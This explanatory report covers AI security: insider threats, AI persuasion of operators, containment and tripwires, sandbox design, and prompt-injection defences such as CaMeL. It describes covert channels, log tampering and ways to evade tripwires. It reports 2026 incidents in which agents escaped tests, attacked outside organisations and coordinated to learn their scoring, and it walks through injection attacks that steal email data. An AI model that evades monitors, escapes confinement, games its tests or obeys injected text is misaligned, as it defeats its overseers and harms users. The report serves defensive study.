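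The assessments come from 20 experts who took part in a May 2025 workshop. They rated spying through human contacts, and exploiting weaknesses in a company's staff and procedures, as highly feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs. These ratings are informed opinions about what attackers could do, not counts of actual thefts. Still, an amateur could easily exploit the example RAND stresses most, an employee who unintentionally reveals something sensitive in casual conversation or at a conference. Logs and two-person rules don't prevent such slips, so a developer depends on training and on limiting what each employee knows.

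### Whether an AI could talk an operator round

In 2015 the evidence that an AI might manipulate its operators was a role-play between humans. Researchers can now test real systems.

In 2025 Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues paid people to answer quiz questions correctly while either a human or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for a particular answer. Although the human persuaders could earn a bonus for succeeding, the model was better at leading people to wrong answers. Like Yudkowsky's gatekeepers, the quiz takers had a financial reason to resist, since wrong answers cost them money.

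In the same year, Francesco Salvi and colleagues found that GPT-4 was clearly more persuasive than a human in short online debates only when it had facts about the person it was debating, such as their age, education and politics. An AI that works with the same operator for months could learn far more about them.

Neither experiment measures how often a trained operator would break a security rule. People are free to change an answer in a quiz or an opinion in a debate, but an operator knows that releasing a model's weights is forbidden, could lose their job for it, and can refuse without winning the argument. Operators can also stop the conversation and ask a colleague. However, an AI would have many chances. If 500 employees each had 20 conversations a day with a model, and one conversation in 10,000 led to a breach, the company could expect about one breach a day.

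The evidence makes the 2015 worry more plausible but doesn't establish how large the risk is. A developer could measure that by running the survey's false-alarm tests on its own staff. An AI instructed to get them to take some forbidden but harmless action would work with them for weeks, and the security team would count how often it succeeded, with and without a second approver. The second approver should probably not talk to the AI, or it could try the same arguments on both people.

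### The costs to research and to whistleblowers

These measures make a research laboratory less pleasant and less productive. Researchers often solve problems because a colleague mentions a trick that worked elsewhere, and compartments prevent such conversations. RAND acknowledges that its two highest levels involve major trade-offs. It expects protecting know-how to reduce productivity more than protecting weights does, because it restricts more of researchers' daily work. If a company's best researchers leave for a less restrictive competitor, the company also loses what they know.

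Vetting can be unfair as well. Many AI researchers in America were born abroad, and vetting that treats relatives in China as a warning sign will burden thousands of honest people. The Justice Department ended its China Initiative, a programme against economic espionage, in 2022 after critics said it had cast suspicion on scientists of Chinese descent. Unfair suspicion also weakens security, because employees who expect it are less likely to report a threat or an approach from a foreign agency.

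The most serious objection concerns whistleblowers. An employee who gathers evidence that a company has hidden a dangerous test result may look just like a spy, because both read files outside their usual work, copy some of them and contact outsiders. In June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, says that the company dismissed him that year over an alleged leak, after he had sent its board a memo criticising its security. OpenAI has denied that his concerns led to his departure. Outsiders can't easily judge such a dispute, because the company holds most of the records.

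Defenders of strict security reply that a warning rarely has to reveal secrets. An employee can report a skipped test to a regulator without revealing the model's weights or how the company trained it. American law also gives people immunity if they disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected legal violation. A California law in force since January 2026 protects certain employees of frontier developers who report catastrophic risks, and requires the largest developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

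The reply works for clear breaches of the law, but much of what worries AI researchers may be legal. It also depends on employees trusting the channel, which is difficult if their managers can read the logs. A company can give control of those records to a separate team, require two people to open an employee's file, and log each access. These rules should apply to executives too. A chief executive who quietly orders a copy of the weights is also an insider, and few employees would feel free to refuse alone.

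## Confining an AI system in a container or a sandbox

An AI agent can have much of the access an employee has, but a developer can't rely on financial background checks or the threat of prison to guard against its misconduct. Instead, the developer can limit which files, machines and networks the agent can reach. Computer scientists have worked on restricting programs this way since the early 1970s, when they worried about dishonest programmers rather than the programs themselves.

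### The confinement problem and the AI box

Butler Lampson, then at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, named the problem in *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973). The paper describes a customer who runs somebody else's program on confidential data, for example by entering their income into a tax program. Operating systems could already stop such a program from opening the customer's other files. Lampson asked how to stop it from passing on the data that the customer had to give it. Such a leak is hard to notice, whereas a program that does its job badly leaves wrong answers as evidence.

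He sorted the possible leaks by the route the data takes:

- Through storage, the program saves the data somewhere its owner can read it later, such as a file.
- Through a legitimate channel, it hides the data in something its owner is supposed to receive. Lampson's example was the bill for using the program, since the amount could encode a few bits.
- Through a covert channel, it uses something that nobody designed to carry information. It could alternate between heavy and light use of the computer, for instance, while a second program measures how fast the machine is running and reads the changes as ones and zeros.

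The simplest remedy is total isolation, in which the confined program calls no other program. Lampson thought this quite impractical, because even ordinary requests to the operating system can leak data. He proposed instead letting a confined program call programs the customer trusts, and requiring any other program it calls to be confined too. To close covert channels, the operating system would have to hide the program's real behaviour, for example by slowing it down. Steven Lipner replied in 1975 that this seemed to reduce performance unreasonably, according to lecture slides from Purdue University.

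Lampson had already suggested an easier alternative: limiting how fast a covert channel can carry data. Whether that is enough depends on the size of the secret. At one bit a second, a 128-bit encryption key leaks in about two minutes, but a terabyte of model weights would take roughly 250,000 years.

*Leakproofing the singularity* (Yampolskiy, 2011; journal publication 2012), the article on containers that Russell and colleagues cited in 2015, applies Lampson's problem to AI. It takes up a question from the philosopher David Chalmers, who had considered keeping a superintelligence in a simulated world that nothing leaks out of. Yampolskiy proposed a protocol for more secure confinement, which he hoped might delay harm from the system while people benefited from it. One of his ideas was to let the AI answer only yes or no. Twenty such answers carry at most 20 bits, enough to identify one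 of about a million possibilities but far too little for a persuasive paragraph.

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) discusses "boxing" and tripwires as ways of limiting what a system can do, rather than shaping its goals. According to a summary from the think tank IEET, Bostrom held that developers would have to set these limits before a system became superintelligent, because it might be impossible to constrain afterwards.

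None of these writers expected confinement to work permanently. *Superintelligence 13*, a set of notes for a reading group on Bostrom's book, compares such methods to slowing down AI research, which gives people time to find a better solution but doesn't solve the problem. In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) calls them "at best temporary safety measures".

### Six requirements for a container

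Two contributors to the 2015 research survey, Jim Babcock and János Kramár, continued the work with Yampolskiy. In *The AGI Containment Problem*, Babcock and colleagues treated a container mainly as a place for tests. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most mental work about as well as people can. Its developers would want to test it before using it, and the tests themselves could be dangerous. The paper sets six requirements:

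- No unintended channels: the AI can affect the outside world only by routes that the researchers chose to open.
- Intact logs: the record of what the AI did is complete, and the AI can't change it.
- Reliable checks: the researchers can inspect the AI and trust what they find.
- Reproducibility: they can run a test again and see the same behaviour.
- Secure reset: they can return everything to an earlier state, and nothing the AI did survives.
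- Test isolation: one test can't pass information to another.

Only the first of these is about escape in the usual sense, while the other five are about whether the researchers can trust their test results. An AI could look harmless by rewriting its logs without leaving the sandbox, or it could leave notes telling its next run which answers the researchers liked.

An air gap, which means disconnecting the computer from every network, solves less than it appears to. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017), a longer companion paper, points out that an air gap doesn't protect the tests or the monitoring software from tampering. It also doesn't stop an AI from altering the hardware it runs on so that some part of the AI survives a reset.

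Babcock and colleagues graded containers by how much they burden the people who use them.

| Level | Burden on researchers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Small, because the measures are simple and convenient | Firewalls, virtual machines, software sandboxes |
| Medium | Noticeable, but costs stay within the same order of magnitude | Specialised hardware, live supervision tested with drills, preventing the AI from building up knowledge of its researchers between runs |
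| Heavy | So large that a team in a race would fall behind | A few yes-or-no answers in shuffled order, computing on data that stays encrypted throughout, a data centre in a very inaccessible place |

They thought light containment would probably not hold a superintelligence. It suited teams that had not yet built a system close to human level and wanted to ensure that a system could not escape before they noticed a breakthrough. Earlier work had focused on heavy containment, which few working researchers would accept.

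*A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI* also raised this concern. It listed "uptake" among the attributes a container should have, meaning that AI builders should want to use it. The container should run the same experiments as an uncontained system, work on different and distributed hardware, cause little slowdown, use little extra memory, and offer familiar tools such as a Unix command line. The survey suggested that a container might even attract users by making AI programs easier to debug. In the 2017 guidelines, Babcock and colleagues described the alternative, in which a researcher runs into a limitation of the container and breaks a safeguard to get around it.

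Developers adopted light containment once it saved them work. Without a sandbox, a programming agent has to ask its user for permission before running many of its commands, and users tire of reading the requests. In a sandbox, the agent asks only when it needs to go beyond the sandbox's limits. Anthropic reported in October 2025 that sandboxing Claude Code had cut permission requests by 84 percent in the company's own use.

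The containment tools available in 2017 were less secure than their reputation suggested. Babcock and colleagues searched a public database of security flaws and found that every major sandboxing and virtualisation product they looked at had had a critical flaw within the previous two years. They recommended combining products that work in different ways, so that a single flaw would not compromise the whole container. They also expected problems with graphics drivers, and with computer clusters, which the tools were not designed to handle. Yampolskiy thanked Elon Musk and the Future of Life Institute for funding part of his work, so some of the institute's money reached a containment researcher.

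### Tripwires

Babcock and colleagues distinguished between technical and semantic tripwires. A technical tripwire monitors how the program runs, for example whether it has changed its own code or is executing somewhere it shouldn't. A semantic tripwire monitors the content of the AI's plans, such as an intention to deceive its developers. They advised researchers to start with technical tripwires, because nobody could design a check on the thoughts of a system whose workings were still unknown. Many of today's models write out their reasoning in ordinary language before they act, so a semantic tripwire can check that text, although it may not match what actually produced the action.

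A tripwire works better if the AI doesn't know about it. The survey proposed studying the risk that an AI could read its container's source code and find a way around the alarms. A container with internal boundaries helps, because the alarms can run in an outer layer that the AI could examine only after breaking through the inner one. Babcock and colleagues also suggested fake escape routes that set off an alarm if the AI tries to use them.

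False alarms are the main difficulty in practice. If a company's agents take a million actions a day and a tripwire wrongly flags one in a thousand, staff have 1,000 false alarms to read every day. They will soon skim them or switch the tripwire off, which Babcock and colleagues warned could be disastrous. Making the tripwire less sensitive reduces false alarms but makes it more likely to miss a slow or unusual breakout. Tripwires for rare, simple events avoid most of this trade-off. No agent in an offline test has a legitimate reason to contact an outside address, so a single connection justifies stopping the test.

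### The proof that containment is undecidable

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues have argued that no container can be perfect even in principle. They released a proof as a preprint, *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), and a journal published a revised version, *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021).

The proof builds on the halting problem. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can take every possible program T and input I and always work out correctly whether T eventually stops when it runs on I. Suppose now that somebody has written a perfect safety checker, Harm(R, D), which always finishes and returns "true" exactly when running program R on input D would harm people. Alfonseca and colleagues construct a program called HaltHarm that takes a pair (T, I) and does two things in order:

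1. It runs T on I, in isolation from the outside world.
2. It carries out some action that harms people.

HaltHarm reaches step 2 only if T stops, and step 1 can't hurt anybody. It therefore harms people if and only if T stops on I, which means that

Harm(HaltHarm, (T, I)) = "true" exactly when T stops on I.

The checker would then solve the halting problem for every T and I. Turing proved that no program can do this, so the perfect checker can't exist. To apply this to AI, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence could run any program, so checking it would be at least as hard as checking every program.

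Within weeks, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge published a reply, *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). CSER accepts the mathematics, which it traces to a 1953 theorem by Henry Gordon Rice, but rejects the popular reading of it. The proof rules out a single procedure that judges every program, but it doesn't prevent engineers from proving things about a particular program, especially one they designed to be predictable. Similarly, no procedure can settle every mathematical statement, yet Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. CSER also questions the assumption that a superintelligence would run arbitrary programs, since developers could build a very capable system that doesn't.

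Alfonseca and colleagues conceded part of this. In 2016 they called containment impossible in principle, but in 2021 they limited that claim to "total containment". They also added a paragraph allowing for approximate methods, whose error rate could be as small as one likes but never zero.

One of their own examples supports the reply. A "busy beaver" is the simple program of a given size that writes the most symbols before it stops, and no general method can identify one. In 2021 they noted that the answer was still unknown for programs with five internal states, because nobody had been able to analyze about 40 of them. An online group that included many amateurs settled the five-state case in 2024 with a computer-checked proof. The work gets harder very quickly as programs grow, and a large neural network is vastly bigger than a five-state machine. But the obstacle in any one case is the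 amount of work, which the theorem does not measure.

A sandbox also has to meet a weaker requirement than the checker in the proof. Alfonseca and colleagues define a system as containable if some strategy blocks it whenever it would do harm and allows it otherwise. Lampson required only that a confined program be unable to leak, and accepted that it might stop working. A sandbox that blocks all network traffic will block many harmless messages, but building it does not require solving the halting problem. Similarly, nobody can always predict whether a program will ever stop, but an operator can end it after an hour.

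The one real limit that remains doesn't depend on the theorem. A sandbox can check whether an address is on a list, but not whether a message sent there will lead to harm. As an operator grants an agent more permissions, the outcome depends more on how the agent uses them.

### The layers of a sandbox today

Developers usually build sandboxes from several kinds of restriction, each of which covers gaps in the others.

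The innermost layer is process isolation. A process is a running program, and the kernel already keeps each one out of the others' memory. An operator can also limit the agent's processes to one folder, or block most of the requests that programs normally make to the kernel. Engineers now use "container" to mean a group of processes isolated in this way with software such as Docker, which is narrower than the 2015 meaning. One known weakness is that all the containers on a machine share one kernel, so a serious flaw in that kernel can let a program escape from any of them.

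A virtual machine adds a second barrier by giving the agent its own kernel. An agent that takes control of this kernel still has to get through the program that manages the virtual machines, which is usually smaller than a kernel and has fewer points to attack. Virtual machines use more memory and start more slowly than containers, although lightweight ones such as Amazon's Firecracker have reduced the difference.

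A network allow-list limits where the agent can connect. The sandbox blocks all traffic except to a proxy, a separate program outside the sandbox that forwards requests only to addresses on the list. The list is less effective at controlling what the agent does at those addresses. Sites where programmers download free software often let them upload files too, so an agent allowed to fetch a library may also be able to publish something. In Lampson's terms, the connection to such a site is a legitimate channel, and closing it would make the agent less useful.

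Scoped credentials apply least privilege to the systems the agent is allowed to use. The operator might give the agent a key that can add to a single project for an hour. It is even safer to keep the key in the proxy, which attaches it to approved requests so that the agent never sees it. Lampson's rule about calling other programs shows why this layer matters, since the sandbox confines the agent but not the outside services that act on its behalf. If an agent can submit code to a service that runs it on an open network, the agent can use that network, and only the limits on its key can prevent this.

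### A coding agent and the six requirements

Suppose a company asks an agent to fix a bug in its billing software. The agent works in a virtual machine with a copy of the code, can download libraries from one public site, and has a key for uploading its changes for an employee to review. The table compares this ordinary arrangement with the requirements in Babcock and colleagues' 2016 paper.

| Requirement | Does the sandbox meet it? | Reason |
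|---|---|---|
| No unintended channels | Partly | It blocks unlisted addresses, but the agent can misuse a permitted one, and programs on shared hardware can signal through timing |
| Intact logs | Only if another machine keeps them | An agent with full control of its virtual machine can edit any log inside it |
| Reliable checks | Partly | The agent can change the project's tests, or write code that passes them without fixing the bug |
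| Reproducibility | No | Chance plays a part in the model's output, and both the model and the libraries change over time |
| Secure reset | Mostly | Deleting the virtual machine removes everything in it, but not what the agent has already uploaded |
| Test isolation | Only if every run has its own storage and accounts | Runs that share a folder, a download cache or a project can leave messages for each other |

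The company can improve on most of these easily. It can record the agent's traffic at the proxy and run the original tests on a fresh copy of the code the agent has never touched. Reproducibility is the hardest to achieve. The company would have to store every response the agent received from the network, keep the exact version of the model, and remove randomness from its output. Even then, graphics processors can round numbers slightly differently when they handle several requests at once, and a small difference early in a long task can change everything after it.

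None of this matters much for a bug fix, since an employee reads the result and can ask for another attempt. It matters more when a run is meant to show how the model behaves. To judge whether a model is safe to release, a developer needs accurate logs and independent runs, and a sandbox designed for everyday programming does not guarantee either.

### Agents that reached outside systems in 2026

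In July 2026 OpenAI found that a large group of agents it was testing for hacking skill had probably attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, between 11 and 13 July. According to the Anadolu Agency, Anthropic announced on 30 July that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during tests going back to April, and that code from one of them had run on 15 outside systems. Reuters reported in September that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth case. The Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September an OpenAI agent in training got past the limits on its internet access and consulted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI's agents had also probed US government websites over the summer.

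OpenAI and Anthropic then paused some of their work. In August OpenAI said it had paused some training of new models for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic halted its external hacking tests and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. After the September incident, OpenAI paused nearly all work in which its most capable models use tools, including training, and said it would resume training only once it was confident in additional safeguards. According to Reuters, it also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably kept to its authorised tasks in internal tests.

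The Anthropic cases resemble a problem that the survey raised in 2015, which was how to run a container on many machines at once "without risk of accidentally connecting it to the internet". Anthropic attributed the breaches to misconfigured tests. The survey discussed containing a superintelligence, but a configuration mistake is just as easy to make with a much weaker system, and a developer that runs thousands of tests has many chances to make one.

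The 2016 requirement that tests must not communicate applies to OpenAI's case. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI agents, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised shared board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

Such a board is dangerous because an agent that finds a way out of its sandbox can share it with the others. Suppose that each of 1,200 agents has a one in a thousand chance of finding a way out. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999^1200, or 70 percent, whether or not the agents can talk to each other. If they are isolated, the operator should expect about one to get out. If they can talk to each other, all 1,200 can get out once one of them finds the way.

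METR also judged that the attack seemed mainly aimed at finding out how the test was scored, rather than stealing the answers. Babcock and colleagues had warned that an AI might tamper with its test environment to protect itself or acquire resources. The agents at OpenAI didn't need either motive, because a system rewarded for high scores in training has an obvious use for information about the scoring.

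These accounts rest largely on what the companies chose to disclose, although METR's investigation provides an outside view of one of them. Neither company has said how many tests it ran without incident, so outsiders cannot calculate how often agents get out. Anthropic made its announcement about three months after the earliest of the tests concerned, which suggests that its alarms either missed the breaches or did not lead to quick action. A tripwire on outgoing connections is among the simplest tripwires in the 2015 and 2017 lists.

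### Offline laboratories and connected agents

The containment literature of 2015 to 2017 describes a different situation from the one developers are in today. Babcock and colleagues were mainly concerned with a system under test in a laboratory, on a cluster of computers connected to each other but not to the internet. They expected only a very small number of people to deal with it directly, so an employer could choose and train them carefully. The system would leave the container only after researchers had found a way to give it the right goals, if it left at all.

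Today's agents are useful because they are connected to other systems. A programming agent needs current libraries and documentation, and an assistant that answers email needs access to its user's inbox. Companies also run very large numbers of agents for customers they don't know. An air gap would defeat the purpose of most of these products, and heavy containment was never intended for them.

In the 2015 documents, the whole AI is inside the box. In most current products, the model runs on the developer's servers, and the sandbox holds only the files and programs that the model operates remotely. One advantage is that an agent that takes over its sandbox won't find its own weights there to copy. But the sandbox can never be completely sealed, because the model has to send instructions in and get results out. If an operator deletes the sandbox, the model keeps running elsewhere and may keep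 notes from the session.

The difference between the two situations is a weaker excuse for what happened in 2026 than it seems, because the agents that broke into other organisations were taking tests. A test of hacking skill doesn't need real companies as targets. Developers can build an imitation network with its own servers and websites and run it on machines with no route to the internet, much as Babcock and colleagues assumed they would.

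Developers have good reasons for not always doing this. Imitations take time to build and soon go out of date, and some skills, such as research on the open web, are hard to measure without the real thing. A model may also recognise the imitation, and its good behaviour there would then be poor evidence of how it would behave elsewhere. The survey raised this problem by asking whether an AI could live in a virtual environment "that doesn't reveal that it's a virtual environment". It may be worse if a model takes a real network for part of the exercise, because it could then attack that network while following its instructions as it understands them.

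An operator can reduce that danger by cutting the route to the real network and checking from outside before every run that it is closed. This doesn't require a more convincing imitation, and it takes little work compared with building the test. It doesn't help with agents that have to be online to do their jobs. For those, the operator has to decide which addresses and keys each task requires, and most users of a product will never look at the resulting list.

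## Protecting agents from prompt injection

An agent can stay inside its sandbox and still do harm, because an outsider may influence how it uses the addresses and keys it has. In prompt injection, an attacker puts text where the agent will read it, and the agent follows that text as if it came from its user. The attacker doesn't need a password or a software flaw. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* that the security company Zscaler found real websites with hidden text meant to get AI agents to make cryptocurrency payments.

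### One stream of text

A language model predicts text one token at a time. Given the tokens t_1 to t_n, it calculates

P(t_(n+1) | t_1, t_2, …, t_n)

which is the probability of each possible next token. It picks one, adds it to the end and repeats the calculation. When an agent summarises a web page, the first few hundred tokens might be the developer's instructions, the next twenty the user's request, and the next 5,000 the page itself. All of them enter the formula as one list. Developers do mark where each part begins, and they train models to give some parts more weight than others. But the markers are tokens too, and the model has only learned to respect them. Nothing in the calculation stops a sentence on the page from changing what the agent does next.

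In September 2022 Riley Goodside showed the effect on GPT-3 with a simple translation service, in which a program pasted a customer's text after an instruction to translate it. In his text, Goodside told the model to ignore the instruction, and it did. He then added a warning to the prompt that the text might contain tricks, but the attack still worked. A day after Goodside's first examples, the programmer Simon Willison named the attack in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022). That same week a recruitment start-up released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer posts about remote work, and strangers soon got it to threaten to overthrow the president.

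In these early cases of direct injection, the attacker typed the text into the system. In February 2023, Kai Greshake and colleagues described indirect injection, in which the attacker leaves the text in a web page, email or file for someone else's AI system to read. For example, a job applicant could hide a line in a CV instructing the recruiter's software to approve the application. Indirect injection is usually more dangerous because the agent acts with the victim's permissions rather than the attacker's. Current models are also worse at resisting it. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 had low failure rates for attacks typed into the chat and higher ones for attacks that arrived through tools and outside content, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026).

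People often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking, in which a user talks a model into breaking its maker's rules, for example by giving out a dangerous recipe. Willison thinks this confusion leads developers to ignore prompt injection, because they assume the worst outcome is embarrassment for the model's maker.

### SQL injection and the confused deputy

Willison took the name from SQL injection, an attack on databases that dates from the 1990s. A vulnerable website builds a database command by pasting in whatever a visitor typed into a form. A visitor who types a piece of a command instead of a name can then read or delete the whole database. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries. The program sends the command with a gap where the visitor's text will go, and supplies the text after the database has set the command's structure. The database then treats the text as a value,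 whatever it contains.

In 2022 Willison hoped that language models could take instructions and data through separate inputs. One version of GPT-3 already accepted two inputs, but text in the data input could still override the instructions. By April 2023 he considered this separation extremely difficult, if not impossible, given how language models were then designed.

In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against comparing prompt injection to SQL injection. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* argues that the comparison encourages security staff to expect a complete fix. Engineers can enforce the difference between commands and values in a database because the database handles them differently. A language model only predicts the next token, so every defence inside it tries to impose a distinction that the technology lacks. The article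 also warns that the history of SQL injection could repeat itself as companies add language models to most of their software. SQL injection peaked around 2010, after many websites had come to depend on databases without protecting them, and it took a decade of breaches to bring better habits.

David C prefers to compare prompt injection with the confused deputy, a problem that Norm Hardy described in 1988. In Hardy's example, a compiler had permission to write in a directory that held both its statistics and the company's billing file. A customer named the billing file as the destination for some output, and the compiler overwrote it. The customer had no right to touch the file, but the compiler used its own permission on the customer's behalf. Hardy's remedy was for customers to hand over a permission with each file name, so that the compiler would never use its own by mistake.

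An agent that reads a stranger's email can be tricked into misusing its authority, as Hardy's compiler was. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" because no fix like Hardy's works inside them. He recommends that designers assume the model will sometimes follow the wrong person's instructions and use ordinary code to limit what it can then do.

### The 2015 remarks on trust

Prompt injection is a security problem under the 2015 definition, since an unauthorised party deliberately manipulates the system. Russell and colleagues also foresaw that networked AI systems would have to "intelligently manage their trust". But they expected attackers to exploit software bugs, and an agent can obey a hostile email even if its software has no bugs. Even if a company proved its operating system, mail program and network code correct, such an email could still make the agent send the company's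 contracts to a stranger.

The reputation models proposed in 2015 for trust between machines rate senders by their past dealings, which doesn't establish whether a new message is safe. A simple model gives a sender with s good and f bad past dealings a score of (s + 1)/(s + f + 2). A website with 998 harmless visits and no bad ones scores 0.999, even if a stranger left a hostile comment there yesterday. A person who has never written before scores 0.5, which doesn't help an email assistant decide what to do with the message. The assistant can't ignore first-time senders, because some of them are new customers.

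*A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI* considered a related attack in the opposite direction, in which the AI writes the hostile text and other programs act on it. The survey asked whether an AI could hide entries in its own logs by adding control characters, which the program displaying the log might execute instead of showing. It also asked when it would be safe to copy and paste text from an AI's output. The survey therefore recognized that text can act as a command to the software that handles it.

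Prompt injection was also harder to foresee because Russell and colleagues, in the priorities document, had in mind agents with separate modules for predictions, goals and decisions. A false web page could mislead such an agent about the world, but it couldn't change the agent's goal, which would be stored in a module that web pages couldn't reach. A language model receives the user's request and the web page in the same input, so text in the page can change what the model tries to do.

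### An email assistant

Willison's *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) names three abilities that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out. Access to an email account can give an agent all three.

A sales manager might use an assistant that reads each new message, searches her mailbox and sends replies. A stranger could send her a message containing a hidden request for her recent contracts. When the assistant opens the message to summarise it, it follows the request, finds the contracts and sends them to the stranger. The manager may never see the message. Removing any one of the assistant's three abilities prevents this theft, but makes the assistant less useful and leaves other risks.

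| Ability removed | Why the theft fails | What can still go wrong | What the manager loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private data: the assistant sees only the new message | It has no contracts to leak | A stranger can make it send false or offensive replies in her name | Replies that draw on earlier correspondence |
| Untrusted content: it reads only messages that colleagues wrote | The stranger's text never reaches the model | A colleague may paste in hostile text or lose control of an account | Help with customers' messages |
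| Sending: it writes drafts, and she sends them | The contracts stay in the mailbox | It can give her a false summary, or attach the contracts to a draft that she sends without checking | Some of the time the assistant saved |

Removing an agent's ability to send data out is usually the least disruptive fix, and software companies tend to choose it. Willison lists 17 products in which researchers found this kind of flaw between April 2023 and June 2025, including versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Slack and Claude. The companies fixed almost all of the flaws promptly, usually by blocking the route data could leave by.

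Preventing the assistant from sending messages does not fully close that route. If the assistant can display images from the web, it can request one from the attacker's server and put stolen text in the image's address. A link that the manager clicks can carry data in the same way. Users can also reopen the route by accident when they connect tools from several suppliers to one agent. One tool might read private files, another fetch web pages and a third post messages. No supplier controls this combination, even if each has made its own tool reasonably safe.

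Willison's test covers only data theft. An assistant that can delete messages or pay bills can do damage without sending the attacker anything. David C therefore advises designers to imagine giving the attacker direct access to every tool the model can use. He also likes a rule that came out of a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model is processing text from some party, it should have only that party's privileges. A stranger can send the manager a message but can't search her mailbox, so an assistant reading the stranger's message couldn't search it either. This rule comes closer to managing trust than a reputation score does, because it depends on who wrote the text. Ordinary code can also enforce it, without relying on the model's judgement.

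### Filters, training and confirmation

Many companies sell filters that check text before an agent reads it. The simplest look for known phrases, which David C considers weak because an attacker can reword the same request endlessly. Trained detectors catch more, and suppliers often advertise high success rates.

If a filter stops 99 percent of attempts, and each attempt is independent of the others, the chance that at least one of n attempts gets through is

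1 − 0.99^n

If a filter blocks 99 percent of injection attempts and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one gets through is about 63 percent for 100 attempts and 99 percent for 459. An attacker can send that many emails at almost no cost. If an attacker instead sent one message each to 100,000 people, about 1,000 would get past the filter. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, calls 99 percent a failing grade in application security.

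A filter can also stop the agent from doing its job. A detector called PromptGuard removes any document it flags, including any information the user needs. In a test with a small model under attack, the agent using PromptGuard finished only 16.19 percent of its users' tasks, according to Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026). An attacker could also add suspicious text to a message to keep the agent from reading it.

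Developers can also train the model itself to ignore instructions in data. They usually run an automatic attack tool against the model, collect the attacks that work and train the model to resist them. According to Help Net Security, researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH in Stockholm compared two such tools on 560 practice tasks. PISmith succeeded on 68.75 percent of the tasks and produced 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39 percent and produced 4,282.

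The researchers then trained one copy of the model on each collection and tested both copies with three attacks not used in training. Under the most effective attack, the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection failed in 19 of 40 tasks, while the other failed in 11 of 40. Simple attacks had already worked on these tasks, so neither figure is a good estimate of how often the model would fail in ordinary use. The samples are also small, but the larger collection gave worse protection in three of the team's four comparisons. The researchers think this is partly because attack tools reuse a successful trick in new wording, so thousands of attacks may teach the model to resist only a few methods.

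PIPETTE is a system that rewards an attack tool for finding new techniques and trains the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request. Against the trained agent, standard attacks succeeded less than 0.5 percent of the time on average. Attackers who kept rewriting their text for about 250 tries still succeeded on up to 10 percent of the 40 difficult tasks. Adaptive testing, in which the attacker adjusts to each defence, has broken many published defences, and *AutoDojo* (2026) provides a benchmark for systematic adaptive testing.

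Asking the user to approve important actions relies on the user's attention rather than the model's judgement, and that attention fades as requests accumulate. Since August 2026, Claude Code has by default replaced many of these requests with an automatic safety check. This interrupts the user less often, but the decision again depends on software that an attacker can try to fool.

### Separating the plan from the data

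CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, puts the security boundary outside the model. It builds on Willison's 2023 design, which uses two language models. The privileged model can use tools but sees only the user's request, and the quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools.

Willison's design had a gap. Suppose a user asks for a document to be sent to Bob, whose address is in some meeting notes. The quarantined model has to find the address, so an attacker who can edit the notes can make it return a different one. The privileged model never reads the attacker's text, but it still sends the document to the wrong person.

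CaMeL closes the gap by tracking where each piece of data came from:

1. The privileged model turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted form of Python.
2. A separate interpreter runs the program. When a step involves untrusted text, it asks the quarantined model for an answer of a fixed type, such as an email address.
3. The interpreter labels every value with its sources. If it calculates a value v from a and b, then sources(v) = sources(a) ∪ sources(b), so a value with any untrusted input stays untrusted.
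4. Before each use of a tool, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy. The policy for sending email might require a trusted address, or the user's approval if the address is not trusted.

Bob's address came from the notes, so the interpreter would stop and ask. Like Hardy's remedy, the labels make permission depend on where a request came from rather than on what the program itself may do. This method doesn't require training a model to recognise attacks. Microsoft has developed a related system called FIDES, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*.

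Researchers disagree about how much CaMeL reduces an agent's usefulness. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes the loss as comparatively modest and predicts that it will shrink as models get better at planning and writing code. *AgentSys* (2026), which proposes a competing design, reports a much worse result for CaMeL on AgentDojo, a public set of everyday agent tasks with built-in attacks. That result is for GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024.

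| Defence | Tasks finished without attacks | Tasks finished under attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating the user's request after the data | 63.23 percent | 47.51 percent | 14.69 percent |
| CaMeL | 29.97 percent | 33.39 percent | 0 percent |
| AgentSys | 64.36 percent | 52.87 percent | 0.78 percent |

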